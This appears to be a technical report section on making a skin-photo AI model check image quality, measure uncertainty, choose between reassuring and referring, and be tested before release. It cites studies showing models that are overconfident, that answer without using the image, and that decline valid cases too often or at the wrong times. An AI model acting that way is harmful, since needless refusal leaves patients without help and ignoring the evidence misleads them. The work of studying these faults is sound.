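An assistant can check whether a photo is usable before it answers. It can also estimate how uncertain its answer is by answering the same question several times or by answering again without the image. These methods catch many bad pictures and unstable answers, but they miss mistakes a model makes every time. An assistant that uses them will also turn away some people who have no dermatologist within reach. Most of the evidence on measuring uncertainty comes from X-rays and other scans, so it is unclear how well it applies to skin photos.

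### Five checks before answering

A cautious assistant could work through five questions in order:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did an image arrive, and does it show skin? | Ask for the photo again |
| Is the lesion sharp, well lit and fully in view? | Ask for a new photo and name the fault |
| Can the assistant describe the lesion's colour, border and surface? | Ask for a closer or wider view |
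| Do the photo and the user's history contain enough to answer the question? | Ask about symptoms, duration and changes |
| Is the risk of a dangerous disease low enough to reassure? | Refer the user to a clinician and say how soon |

The description comes before the diagnosis because Wang and colleagues found that this order made MedGemma-4B more accurate and made it decline more often when the lesion was covered.

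The photo from the man with the bedside lamp would fail the second check. The assistant should explain that the yellow light hides the mole's true colours, and ask for a sharp close-up taken by a window and a second photo from further away. It should also ask whether the mole has grown or bled. If it has, the assistant should refer him to a doctor at once, because a better photo is unlikely to change that advice.

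### Checking the photo

Prompting the assistant to classify the image first prevents many answers to blank or unrelated pictures. Miah and colleagues added separate software that uses CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, to score how well parts of the image fit the question. The software combines this score with the assistant's own classification. The share of unsuitable images that got through fell from 24% to 9% for GPT-5.4 and from 15% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

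The combined check probably rejected many suitable images too. The reported accuracies imply that GPT-5.4 alone rejected fewer than 2% of them, while the combined system may have rejected as many as 28%. The CLIP score was also no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another patient's.

An image can match the question and still be too poor to judge. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2020), in *TrueImage*, built a quality check for photos that patients send to dermatologists. It finds skin by its colour, takes 100 small squares of it and looks for blur by calculating:

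L = ∂²P/∂x² + ∂²P/∂y²

P is the brightness at each point. L is large where brightness changes abruptly, as it does at the edge of a fine pigment line. In a blurred picture the changes are gradual, so L varies little across the square. To check lighting, TrueImage uses pixels darker than 50 or brighter than 205 on a 0-to-255 scale. To check framing, it measures how much of the picture's centre is skin. At one setting it rejected about half of the poor photos and kept about 80% of the good ones. A more lenient setting kept over 95% of the good photos but rejected only a tenth of the poor ones.

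Engel (2026), in *Beyond Blur*, screened SCIN cases by how clearly their photos showed the fine lines of the skin, using up to three views per case. When three dermatologists agreed on whether a case was usable, the check kept 94% of the usable cases and rejected 84% of the unusable ones. When they disagreed, it kept 90% and rejected only 50%. Part of the difficulty is that experts don't always agree on which photos are usable.

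Engel set the threshold to keep at least 90% of usable cases because rejecting a good photo can prevent a patient from getting care, while passing a bad one mainly wastes a doctor's time. This assumes a doctor looks at the photo next. If an assistant answers by itself, a bad photo that passes can lead to a silent failure, so the check should be stricter or the answer more cautious.

A general model may not judge image quality well on its own. In *DrVD-Bench* (2025), a test on medical images, OpenAI's older o3 model scored 62% overall at judging image quality, where guessing gives 49%. It did better at recognising noise, scoring 84% against 42% for guessing.

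### Getting a second photo

Poor photos are common enough for these checks to matter. The review *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology* cites several studies in which roughly 10% to 40% of patients' own photos were of low quality.

Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool*, tested whether instant feedback helps patients take better photos. They gave 98 patients at Stanford's skin clinics an iPhone running TrueImage 2.0, a newer version trained on 1,700 patient photos. If the software rejected a picture, it named the fault and let the patient try again, up to four times. Patients took 1.7 photos on average and spent an extra 30 seconds.

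Three dermatologists judged the results. The reported percentages imply that the number of patients with a poor photo fell from 34 to 15, or by 56%. The abstract gives 68%, which may refer only to patients whose photos eventually passed. For 13 patients, no photo passed in four attempts. An assistant should therefore limit retakes and then refer the user instead of guessing.

The pilot had no control group, so some patients might have done better on a second try without any feedback. It also took place in well-lit clinics, where a coordinator could help. But the software named the fault without explaining how to fix it, whereas an assistant could easily add "tap the mole on the screen to focus".

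Requests for another photo work less well when they arrive later. In *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*, people who had been treated for melanoma sent in photos of skin that worried them. The nurse who reviewed the photos asked for more 111 times. Patients sent them 48 times and failed to 61 times, despite their history and knowing that someone was waiting. An assistant that replies within seconds has a better chance of getting the second photo.

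### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to measure doubt is to ask the model for a confidence rating, but this rating was almost useless on patients' skin photos. Dolphin and Knowles asked three models to rate their confidence in their diagnoses from 1 to 5 on 318 SCIN cases. Ratings for the top diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 and barely varied from case to case. Their correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was only 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no relationship. An app that referred users only when the model's rating was low would miss most of the cases that dermatologists found hard.

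Higher ratings went with better answers. When Gemini rated a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one of three dermatologists had listed it 67% of the time, compared with only 47% for GPT-4o-mini. But these figures pool each model's first, second and third choices, so they may mostly show that the models rate their first choice above their third. That doesn't help to tell an easy case from a hard one.

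Older models gave similar results on other kinds of medical image. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a confidence of 90 on 99.4% of wrist X-rays. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's average confidence in its reading of heart tracings was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong.

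*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) attributes this to the later stages of training, which make models more accurate but also inflate their confidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tried prompting open models with step-by-step reasoning, penalties for mistakes and other strategies, but none consistently improved calibration.

Rescaling the ratings afterwards worked much better. Byun and colleagues fitted a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. On open-ended questions, this cut the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 4. Rescaling makes the number less misleading, but it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't catch any more of the wrong ones. It also needs correct diagnoses for a sample of similar photos.

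### Asking the same question many times

Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same photo and question can produce different diagnoses. If a model gives the same diagnosis every time, that diagnosis is more likely to be right. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared this consistency with the models' stated confidence in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases, 20 times each. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones.

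| AUC | Stated confidence | Agreement among 20 answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 0.10 either way, so agreement was clearly better than stated confidence only for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer would have to test each new model to know which signal to trust.

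In free text, "eczema" and "atopic dermatitis" are the same answer in different words. *Semantic entropy* handles this by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how much they vary. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, collected 15 answers to each question and calculated:

entropy = −Σ P(C) log₁₀ P(C)

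P(C) is the share of the answers in group C. If all 15 answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, and if they all differ in meaning, it is 1.18. If an assistant answers "eczema" 12 times and "psoriasis" 3 times, the entropy is 0.22, so the answer passes the study's stricter limit of 0.3. If it answers "eczema" 9 times, "psoriasis" 4 times and "ringworm" twice, the entropy is 0.40, and the system would withhold the answer.

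On 706 questions about scans and X-rays, GPT-4o was right 51.7% of the time. With the stricter limit it answered only 334 questions, but was right on 76.3% of them. GPT-4.1 rose from 54.8% to 68.3% while answering 499. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't fit the paper's other figures.)

Much of this improvement came from declining hard types of question rather than from detecting wrong answers within a type. One of the two datasets mixes easy questions, such as which organ a scan shows, with hard ones about what is abnormal. GPT-4o's accuracy there rose from 59% to 79%, but it would have reached about 73% just by answering fewer of the hard questions, with no better accuracy on any type. This helps a skin app little, because nearly all its users ask about abnormalities. On those questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 12.8% overall and 9.7% (3 of 31) on the ones it was allowed to answer.

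With GPT-4o, the method took about six seconds and cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for checking whether pairs of answers meant the same thing. A company could reduce the cost by sampling fewer answers or using a cheaper model for the comparisons.

Agreement also fails when a model is consistently wrong. Byun and colleagues measured the confidence of eight open models by the agreement among 20 answers, and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. The largest Qwen3-VL model averaged 95% confidence but was right 65% of the time. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) reports that skin-lesion classifiers were more uncertain on ambiguous cases but less uncertain on misleading ones, where every model was confidently wrong. In tests by Miah and colleagues, semantic entropy was poor at detecting blank or unrelated images (AUC 0.61), because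 a model can invent the same finding every time.

### Answering with and without the image

If an assistant gives the same answers when the photo is missing, the photo may not have influenced them. A simple measure of its influence is:

change = ½ × Σ |share of answers with the image − share without it|

Suppose the assistant answers "harmless mole" 12 times out of 15 and "melanoma" 3 times. Without the photo, the counts are 11 and 4. The share of "harmless mole" answers falls only from 0.80 to 0.73, so the photo makes almost no difference.

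A small change alone doesn't show that the model ignored the photo. Most moles are harmless, so a model that did use a photo of a harmless one would also give the answer it would have given without it. A small change is a reason not to treat the reply as evidence about this particular mole, but it can't show that the reply is wrong.

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) points out that removing the whole image is also an imprecise test, because everything in the picture disappears at once. Erasing only the lesion is more precise. But digital editing leaves traces that a model might react to, so the researchers also prepared control images that were edited but still showed the lesion.

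Researchers have started to combine this idea with repeated answers. *VIHD* (2026) compares the groups of answers a model gives with and without parts of the image masked, and *UniVRSE* (2025) measures how sensitive the answers are to the visual information. Byun and colleagues found that adding such a signal to a model's confidence raised the AUC for separating right from wrong answers by 0.05 on average, and by 0.07 on open-ended questions. The gain is modest, but unlike rescaling, adding the signal changes which answers the system withholds.

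### Training a model to admit doubt

Existing models often decline at the wrong times. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested them on spatial questions about non-medical pictures in which the object asked about was sometimes hidden. No model scored above 55% on both the share of unanswerable questions it declined and the share of its refusals that were correct.

Training on unanswerable examples helps. As Ahmed and colleagues showed, it can nearly eliminate answers to blank images, though their model then also declined many valid ones. Another approach is to train the model to state a realistic confidence. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, did this for MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, partly with a penalty based on the *Brier score*:

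penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p and states confidence c, its average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is smallest when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence raises the average penalty. The training cut calibration error by at least 60% on three sets of medical questions without making the models less accurate. It also improved their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by at least 26%, which rescaling the confidence scores can't do.

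"I can't tell because the edge of the mole is out of focus" is more helpful to a user than "I can't tell". *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises existing training data for marking questions only as answerable or not, without saying what evidence is missing. The usual tests also leave out blurred photos. *Dr. No* (2026), which tries to make models abstain by adjusting their internal activity, uses tests in which the right option is missing or the question doesn't fit the picture. A model could do well on these tests and still diagnose a mole from a blurred photo.

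### Handing the photo to a specialised classifier

A general assistant could also send the picture to a model built for the task. This can help, since a network trained on wrist X-rays did better at finding fractures than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the assistant has to choose a classifier whose labels cover the user's problem.

An assistant can identify a skin concern accurately and still choose the wrong tools. *SkinAgent AI* (Shahriar, Sayem and colleagues, 2026) describes a skincare assistant that sends photos to separate modules for acne, pores and wrinkles. The image model that distinguishes these three concerns was 99.8% accurate on the researchers' own images, but the complete system picked exactly the right set of tools in only 63% of 240 test cases and finished the task correctly in 47%. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the figures may be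 too favourable. Some tasks also involved product information and shopping, which a diagnostic assistant wouldn't need.

The classifier must also work well on ordinary phone photos. The ten skin cancer apps in the December 2026 study did poorly even on clinic photos, so passing a photo to one of them could make the assistant's answer worse. A sensible assistant would treat a classifier's score as one more piece of evidence, adjust it for how common the disease is among the assistant's users, and keep the option of referring the user to a clinician.

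### When reassurance is justified

The choice between reassuring and referring depends on the risk of cancer and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the lesion is malignant, M the cost of missing a cancer and R the cost of a referral, including travel, worry and the doctor's time. If a referral always finds the cancer, the average costs are:

cost of reassuring = p × M

cost of referring = R

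Reassuring is better only if:

p < R ÷ M

If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a referral, the assistant should reassure only when the risk is below 1%. That ratio is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. A ratio of 20 would raise the threshold to 5%, and a ratio of 1,000 would lower it to 0.1%.

The rule shows why a bad photo should rarely lead to reassurance. Suppose 3% of moles that seem to have darkened are malignant. If the man with the lamp sends a good photo and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity clears it, his risk falls to 0.4%, and the assistant can reassure him. On the inadequate photos from Reddit, the 2021 ModelDerm classifier had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 83%. If a classifier like that cleared his mole, his risk would still be 1.7%, so he should see a doctor. If the photo gives no information about the mole, his risk remains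 3%.

The risk that remains after an all-clear also depends on who the users are. If 10% of the lesions in a group are malignant, a lesion that the better classifier clears still has a 1.4% chance of being malignant. If the threshold for reassurance is 1%, the assistant could not reassure anyone in that group based on this classifier alone.

All of this requires a realistic estimate of p, which the stated confidence of current models doesn't provide. Semantic entropy doesn't provide one either, because it measures how much the answers vary, not how likely cancer is.

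### What a refusal costs

A system that declines too often can fail the people it was meant to help. Google found this when it tested an AI system for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

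Patients with a rejected image had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe a tension between the image quality the model required and what the clinics could provide.

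The researchers then had eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A skin app could do the same by sending doubtful photos to a dermatologist online. Most general assistants have no specialist to consult, and paying for one would remove much of their cost advantage.

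Distance also changes the referral threshold. If a long journey triples the burden of a referral, the threshold rises from 1% to 3%. If only half of the people referred manage to see a doctor, but all of them bear the burden, the threshold doubles. Taken literally, the rule would have the assistant reassure people with poor access to care at risks for which it would refer others. That is a good reason to tell users the risk instead of calling the lesion harmless. They can then decide whether the journey is worthwhile, or show the photo to a pharmacist or a local nurse.

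An assistant has more reason to answer about a common rash than about a mole, because calling a melanoma harmless does far more harm than misnaming a rash. A user who gets no answer will probably search the web, and in the Reddit test laypeople who did so named the right disease half as often as the classifier. If an assistant says "this looks like eczema, but see a doctor if it blisters or spreads", the user gets some help and a way to notice a mistake.

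### Who gets turned away

Withholding doubtful answers raises average accuracy, but it can widen the gap between groups if the confidence score works better for one of them. In this invented example, a system withholds 300 answers in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before withholding | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Wrong answers among the 300 withheld | 150 | 120 |
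| Right answers among those given | 650 of 700 (93%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |

In group B, the score is no better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold, so withholding them doesn't help. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 33, even though both lose the same number of answers. This could happen with skin tone. Fazla and colleagues found that confidence scores tend to be worst where models are least accurate, and *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* lists a fairness gap on darker skin among its limitations.

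A quality check could also reject photos of dark skin more often than photos of light skin. TrueImage measures dim lighting by counting pixels below a fixed brightness, and very dark skin can fall below it even in good light. It is unclear from the published results whether this happens. TrueImage 2.0 separated good photos from poor ones with an AUC of 0.79 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.75 for types IV to VI. The second group had only 63 images, so its AUC is uncertain by about 0.13 either way. The pilot included nobody with type VI skin.

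Even equal AUCs would not show that the check is fair. If it scored all photos of dark skin slightly lower, the AUC for that group would stay the same, but more of those photos would fall below the fixed threshold. Fairness depends on the share of *usable* photos that the check rejects in each group. Dermatologists rated photos of light and dark skin in the DDI collection as similar in quality, so a much higher rejection rate for dark skin on such photos would point to a fault in the check.

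Rejection also depends on where people get their care and who takes the picture. In a US eye-screening study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of the retinal photos from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics, which employed a trained photographer. Requests for new photos can also affect groups unequally. In the melanoma study, patients in Cambridge left 38 of 53 such requests unanswered, compared with 23 of 56 in Grampian, in north-east Scotland.

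## Testing before release

A high average score on held-out images doesn't show that an assistant is ready for users' photos. Two models with the same score can behave differently with a new camera or on another skin tone. A useful test needs photos like those users take, pictures the assistant should decline, and enough cancers in each group to measure how many it misses. Some faults will still appear only when the system runs on real uploads.

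### Ten models with the same score

Developers usually train a model on most of their images and measure its accuracy on a random sample they held back. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on that sample but behave differently on other data. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random numbers a network starts from, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

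They illustrate this with the start of an epidemic, when infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.2 with D = 10, so early case counts can't separate the two. Yet in the standard model, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 15% with the second.

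D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were close on 3,712 ordinary test images but varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from training (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

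The evidence on skin is weaker. Ten skin classifiers, also identical except for their random start, varied more in accuracy within some Fitzpatrick types than overall. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance for type IV (p = 0.03, 798 images), but plausibly was for type II (p = 0.29, 437 images). Type V had only 109 images. One p-value of 0.03 among four tests is weak evidence, and the researchers call these results exploratory. A larger experiment on everyday photos showed the effect much more clearly. Fifty identically trained networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

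Underspecification causes faults that vary from one training run to the next, so a developer can't assume that a retrained model keeps its predecessor's strengths, even if the average score hasn't changed. Faults caused by shortcuts, a better-known problem, are more consistent. If doctors draw ink marks around lesions they suspect, every model trained on those pictures will tend to learn that ink means cancer.

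### A test plan

A developer could test a skin assistant in six steps:

1. State which pictures and questions the assistant should handle. "Close-ups of moles and rashes on adults, with the question of what it is or whether to see a doctor" is specific enough to test. "Skin health" isn't.
2. Collect photos with reliable diagnoses for every combination of skin type and condition. Suspicious growths need a biopsy. For rashes, dermatologists who examined the patient can supply the diagnosis, and harmless moles need follow-up, because few doctors would cut them out for a test.
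3. Photograph each lesion several times, with different phones and in different light. Let patients take the pictures.
4. Add pictures that the assistant should not diagnose. These include a missing upload, a covered lesion, a badly blurred mole, a carpet and a disease outside the stated scope.
5. Send everything through the finished product, from the phone's camera to the reply on the screen, and submit each picture more than once.
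6. Repeat the whole test for each new version of the model, the instructions it receives or the software that prepares the image.

Photographing each lesion several times makes the second step practical because the developer needs fewer lesions. With three skin-type groups, four groups of conditions and 50 lesions in each combination, the developer needs 600 lesions. Photographing each one with three phones in three kinds of light produces 5,400 pictures, which would otherwise require 5,400 different lesions.

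Patients should take the photos used in testing, because clinicians' photos leave out much of the distribution shift. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a 2020 review, covered nine studies of six apps. Clinicians, not the apps' users, chose the lesions and took the photos, and the apps could not evaluate many of the images.

Submitting each picture more than once shows how much the answers vary by chance. If an assistant changes its advice on 8% of identical resubmissions and on 20% of lesions when they are photographed with a different phone, the change of phone accounts for roughly 12 of those 20 percentage points.

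Each picture the assistant should decline, such as one of a covered mole, needs an answerable partner, such as the same mole uncovered. Otherwise an assistant that declines everything would pass. Mayer and colleagues similarly paired images in their test of unusual anatomy. When shown a rare variant, GPT-5 gave the answer for typical anatomy 49% of the time, compared with 12% for three medical students. A similar test for skin could pair ordinary dark melanomas with pale ones and count how often the assistant calls the pale ones harmless.

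Testing the finished product matters because a model can behave differently there than through a programming interface. In Asadi and colleagues' tests of missing images, chat apps detected the problem more often than programming interfaces did. Behavior can also differ between versions of a product, but researchers often don't report which one they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 27% of 131 studies of eye-imaging products reported the version.

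### Measures for free-text answers

Graders can record three things about each reply: whether it gives a diagnosis, whether that diagnosis is right, and whether it includes a warning specific to this picture. Any diagnosis of a picture that the assistant should have declined counts as wrong. Coverage is still the share of cases answered, and three other measures follow:

silent failure rate = wrong answers without a specific warning ÷ all cases

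needless abstention = answerable cases declined ÷ all answerable cases

missed malignancies = malignant lesions without advice to have them examined soon ÷ all malignant lesions

The AURC doesn't apply directly to free-text answers, because they come with no score for ranking the cases. The table shows invented results for two versions of an assistant on 1,000 cases. Of these, 800 are answerable, and 100 of those 800 are malignant.

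| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Right answers | 640 | 560 |
| Wrong answers with a specific warning | 90 | 80 |
| Silent failures | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Needless abstentions | 16 of 800 (2%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |
| Missed malignancies | 12 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

Version B has far fewer silent failures, partly because it declines more often. But it misses more cancers, because it sometimes replies only "I can't tell from this photo" without suggesting that anyone look at the lesion. An assistant could miss no cancers by sending everyone to a doctor, so the developer should also report how many people with harmless lesions it refers.

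All of these figures need a breakdown by skin type, condition, phone and lighting, with the number of cases beside each percentage.

### Checking the graders

Graders need written rules, including what counts as a specific warning, before they see any answers. Two dermatologists can then grade each reply separately, without knowing which version wrote it, and a third can settle disagreements. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

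κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists answered yes-or-no questions about 200 X-rays. They agreed on 81%. Chance alone would give about 50%, so the agreement statistic κ was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two of the study's radiologists also classified 22 cases, nearly all of them model errors, by likely cause. They chose the same category for only seven, and κ was 0.08. Graders may therefore be much less reliable at judging why an assistant went wrong than at judging whether it did.

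A language model can grade thousands of replies, but it makes mistakes of its own. In the Yale study, the automated grader rejected nearly a fifth of the answers that dermatologists had accepted. If dermatologists also grade a random sample, the developer can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for silent failures and correct the total:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

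If the grader flags 10% of replies as silent failures, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is about 6.7%. The sample used to estimate sensitivity and specificity has to include replies that the grader passed. Both need to be estimated separately for each model, because a grader may score some styles of writing, or its own replies, too generously. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge several models, including GPT-5.

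Simpler software for extracting a model's answers can also make mistakes. When Lotfinia and colleagues shortened their prompt, one model mostly returned nothing, and the few answers recorded for it were all "No". The software had taken them from the abbreviation "No." in sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* when they scrambled images to see whether a model's answers changed. The model's full reply changed 99.7% of the time, but the option it chose changed only 48% of the time. Comparing the wording would have made the model look almost perfectly sensitive to the image.

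### Swapping and removing the image

A right answer may owe nothing to the photo, and swapping the photo for another is a direct way to find out. Lotfinia and colleagues asked open models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. They then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray that had the same correct answer, and again with one that had the opposite answer. A model that uses the image should change its answer often in the second case and seldom in the first:

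swap score = share of right answers that change with an opposite image − share that change with a same-answer image

| | Opposite image | Same-answer image | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 54% | 22% | 31 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 54% | 24% | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 26% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15% | 14% | 1 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often with either kind of swap, so the changes had little to do with the finding. Even the best three models kept about half of their right answers when the image contradicted those answers.

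Much of this did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. A text-only model, given no images, answered 55% of all the questions correctly, compared with 47% for Mistral and 48% for LLaVA-Med. It scored 92% on a subset in which the finding was always present, so answering "yes" to every question would have scored 100%.

Removing the image is easier than swapping it, but the results are harder to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues substituted a photo of a cat for the X-ray, every answer from the three models that normally used the image was "no", so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no". Gemma usually declined to answer, and most of its refusals stated that the picture did not show a chest.

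Zafar and colleagues' results show how much a test's outcome can depend on what replaces the real image. On 400 medical questions, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 57% of the time with the real image and 35% with none. A version trained further on medical image questions scored 59% and 55%, so it seemed to have nearly stopped using the image. But with a blank grey image instead of the real one, both models' scores fell by about 13 percentage points. Perhaps the original model more often declined to answer when it received no image, as it should.

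Zafar and colleagues also replaced each image with a lookalike that had a different answer in the dataset. The models' scores fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 on everyday ones. The medical figure may exaggerate the problem because the lookalike's answer could be to a different question, in which case the original answer might still be right for the new picture. The researchers chose training pairs by the same rule, and some of those pairs had a similarity of 1.00 and may have been the same picture.

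To test a model on skin photos, a tester would swap a photo of one mole for a photo of another, matching the skin tone, body site and phone. If all the melanoma photos came from a clinic and all the harmless mole photos came from people's homes, the model could base its answers on a ruler or a bedspread in the picture instead of the lesion.

Testers can check whether a model uses the relevant part of an image by covering that part and seeing whether the answer changes. Covering the area a radiologist had marked changed 18% to 34% of correct answers for Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen, while covering an equal area in a corner changed 3% to 10%. Two radiologists who took the same test changed 38% and 13% of their own correct answers, so there is no obvious pass mark. The models were, if anything, less confident in the answers that depended on the marked area, so high confidence isn't evidence that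 a model used it.

### Questions that need no picture

*B-Clean*, a method from Asadi and colleagues, removes benchmark questions that models can answer without the image. The tester asks each model every question without its image and deletes any question that at least one model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark and deletes any questions that model can answer.

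| | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 62% → 15% | 64% → 22% | 69% → 23% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 514 of 2,000 | 66% → 41% | 66% → 39% | 78% → 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (30 subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 81% → 73% |

B-Clean also deletes many sound questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right 49% of the time, so B-Clean would discard about half of a perfect five-option benchmark. It also makes scores artificially low, because it keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. After this filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing.

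GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two of the benchmarks after the cleaning, but the gap between them was then less than 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

B-Clean may work better for open-ended questions about skin than for multiple-choice ones, because a model is less likely to guess the right disease by chance without a list of options. It would still tend to remove questions about common diseases such as eczema, which a model can guess from "itchy rash". Developers should therefore report results on both the full set and the cleaned set.

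A model can also score well without relying much on the images if its training data included the test. DDI, SCIN and Fitzpatrick17k are available to researchers, and companies train models on huge collections of internet material. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions without images. This suggests the model had learned something about the benchmarks, though not necessarily the answers.

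The safest test set is private and uses photos taken after the model's training cutoff. The tester also needs an account whose uploads the company won't use for training. A model that does much better on a public set than on a private set of similar difficulty was probably trained on some of the public set.

### How many cancers a test needs

Suppose a test includes 48 cancers on dark skin, as DDI does, and an assistant catches 43 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%. The range of true values that fits this result is:

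interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of cancers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 78% to 95%, so the assistant might miss as few as one cancer in 20 or more than one in five. Some published tests are far smaller. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, the app flagged five of six melanomas, which gives a sensitivity of 83% with an interval of 44% to 97%.

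Testers need many cancer cases to show that an assistant rarely misses cancer. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no miss among n cancers is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1%, this falls below 5% at 299 cancers. An assistant therefore has to catch all of about 300 cancers before a tester can claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1%. If it misses one, the tester needs about 470 cancers to make the same claim. The result applies only to the group tested, so making the claim separately for dark skin requires another 300 cancers on dark skin.

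A test comparing sensitivity between two groups also needs many cancers, about 200 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%.

Extra photos of the same lesions don't solve this, because an assistant that misses a melanoma in one picture will probably miss it in the next:

effective number = photos ÷ [1 + (photos per lesion − 1) × correlation]

If the tester takes nine photos of each of 48 cancers and the correlation between results for the same cancer is 0.7, the 432 photos provide about as much information as one photo each of 65 different cancers.

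Photographing the same lesions with each phone is a much better way to compare phones, because every lesion serves as its own control. Only lesions where the assistant's result differs between phones affect the comparison. If the assistant catches 16 cancers in the first phone's photos that it misses in the second's, and 4 the other way round, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). A split of 12 to 8 could easily be due to chance.

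If 1% of uploaded lesions are malignant, a developer would need about 30,000 uploads to collect 300 cancers. Test sets therefore have to contain a much larger share of cancers than ordinary use does, so the developer has to recalculate how often a lesion flagged as malignant would be malignant in ordinary use.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, also called a *shadow trial*, a system runs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees its answers. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see a major gap in evidence about how medical AI performs where people will use it.

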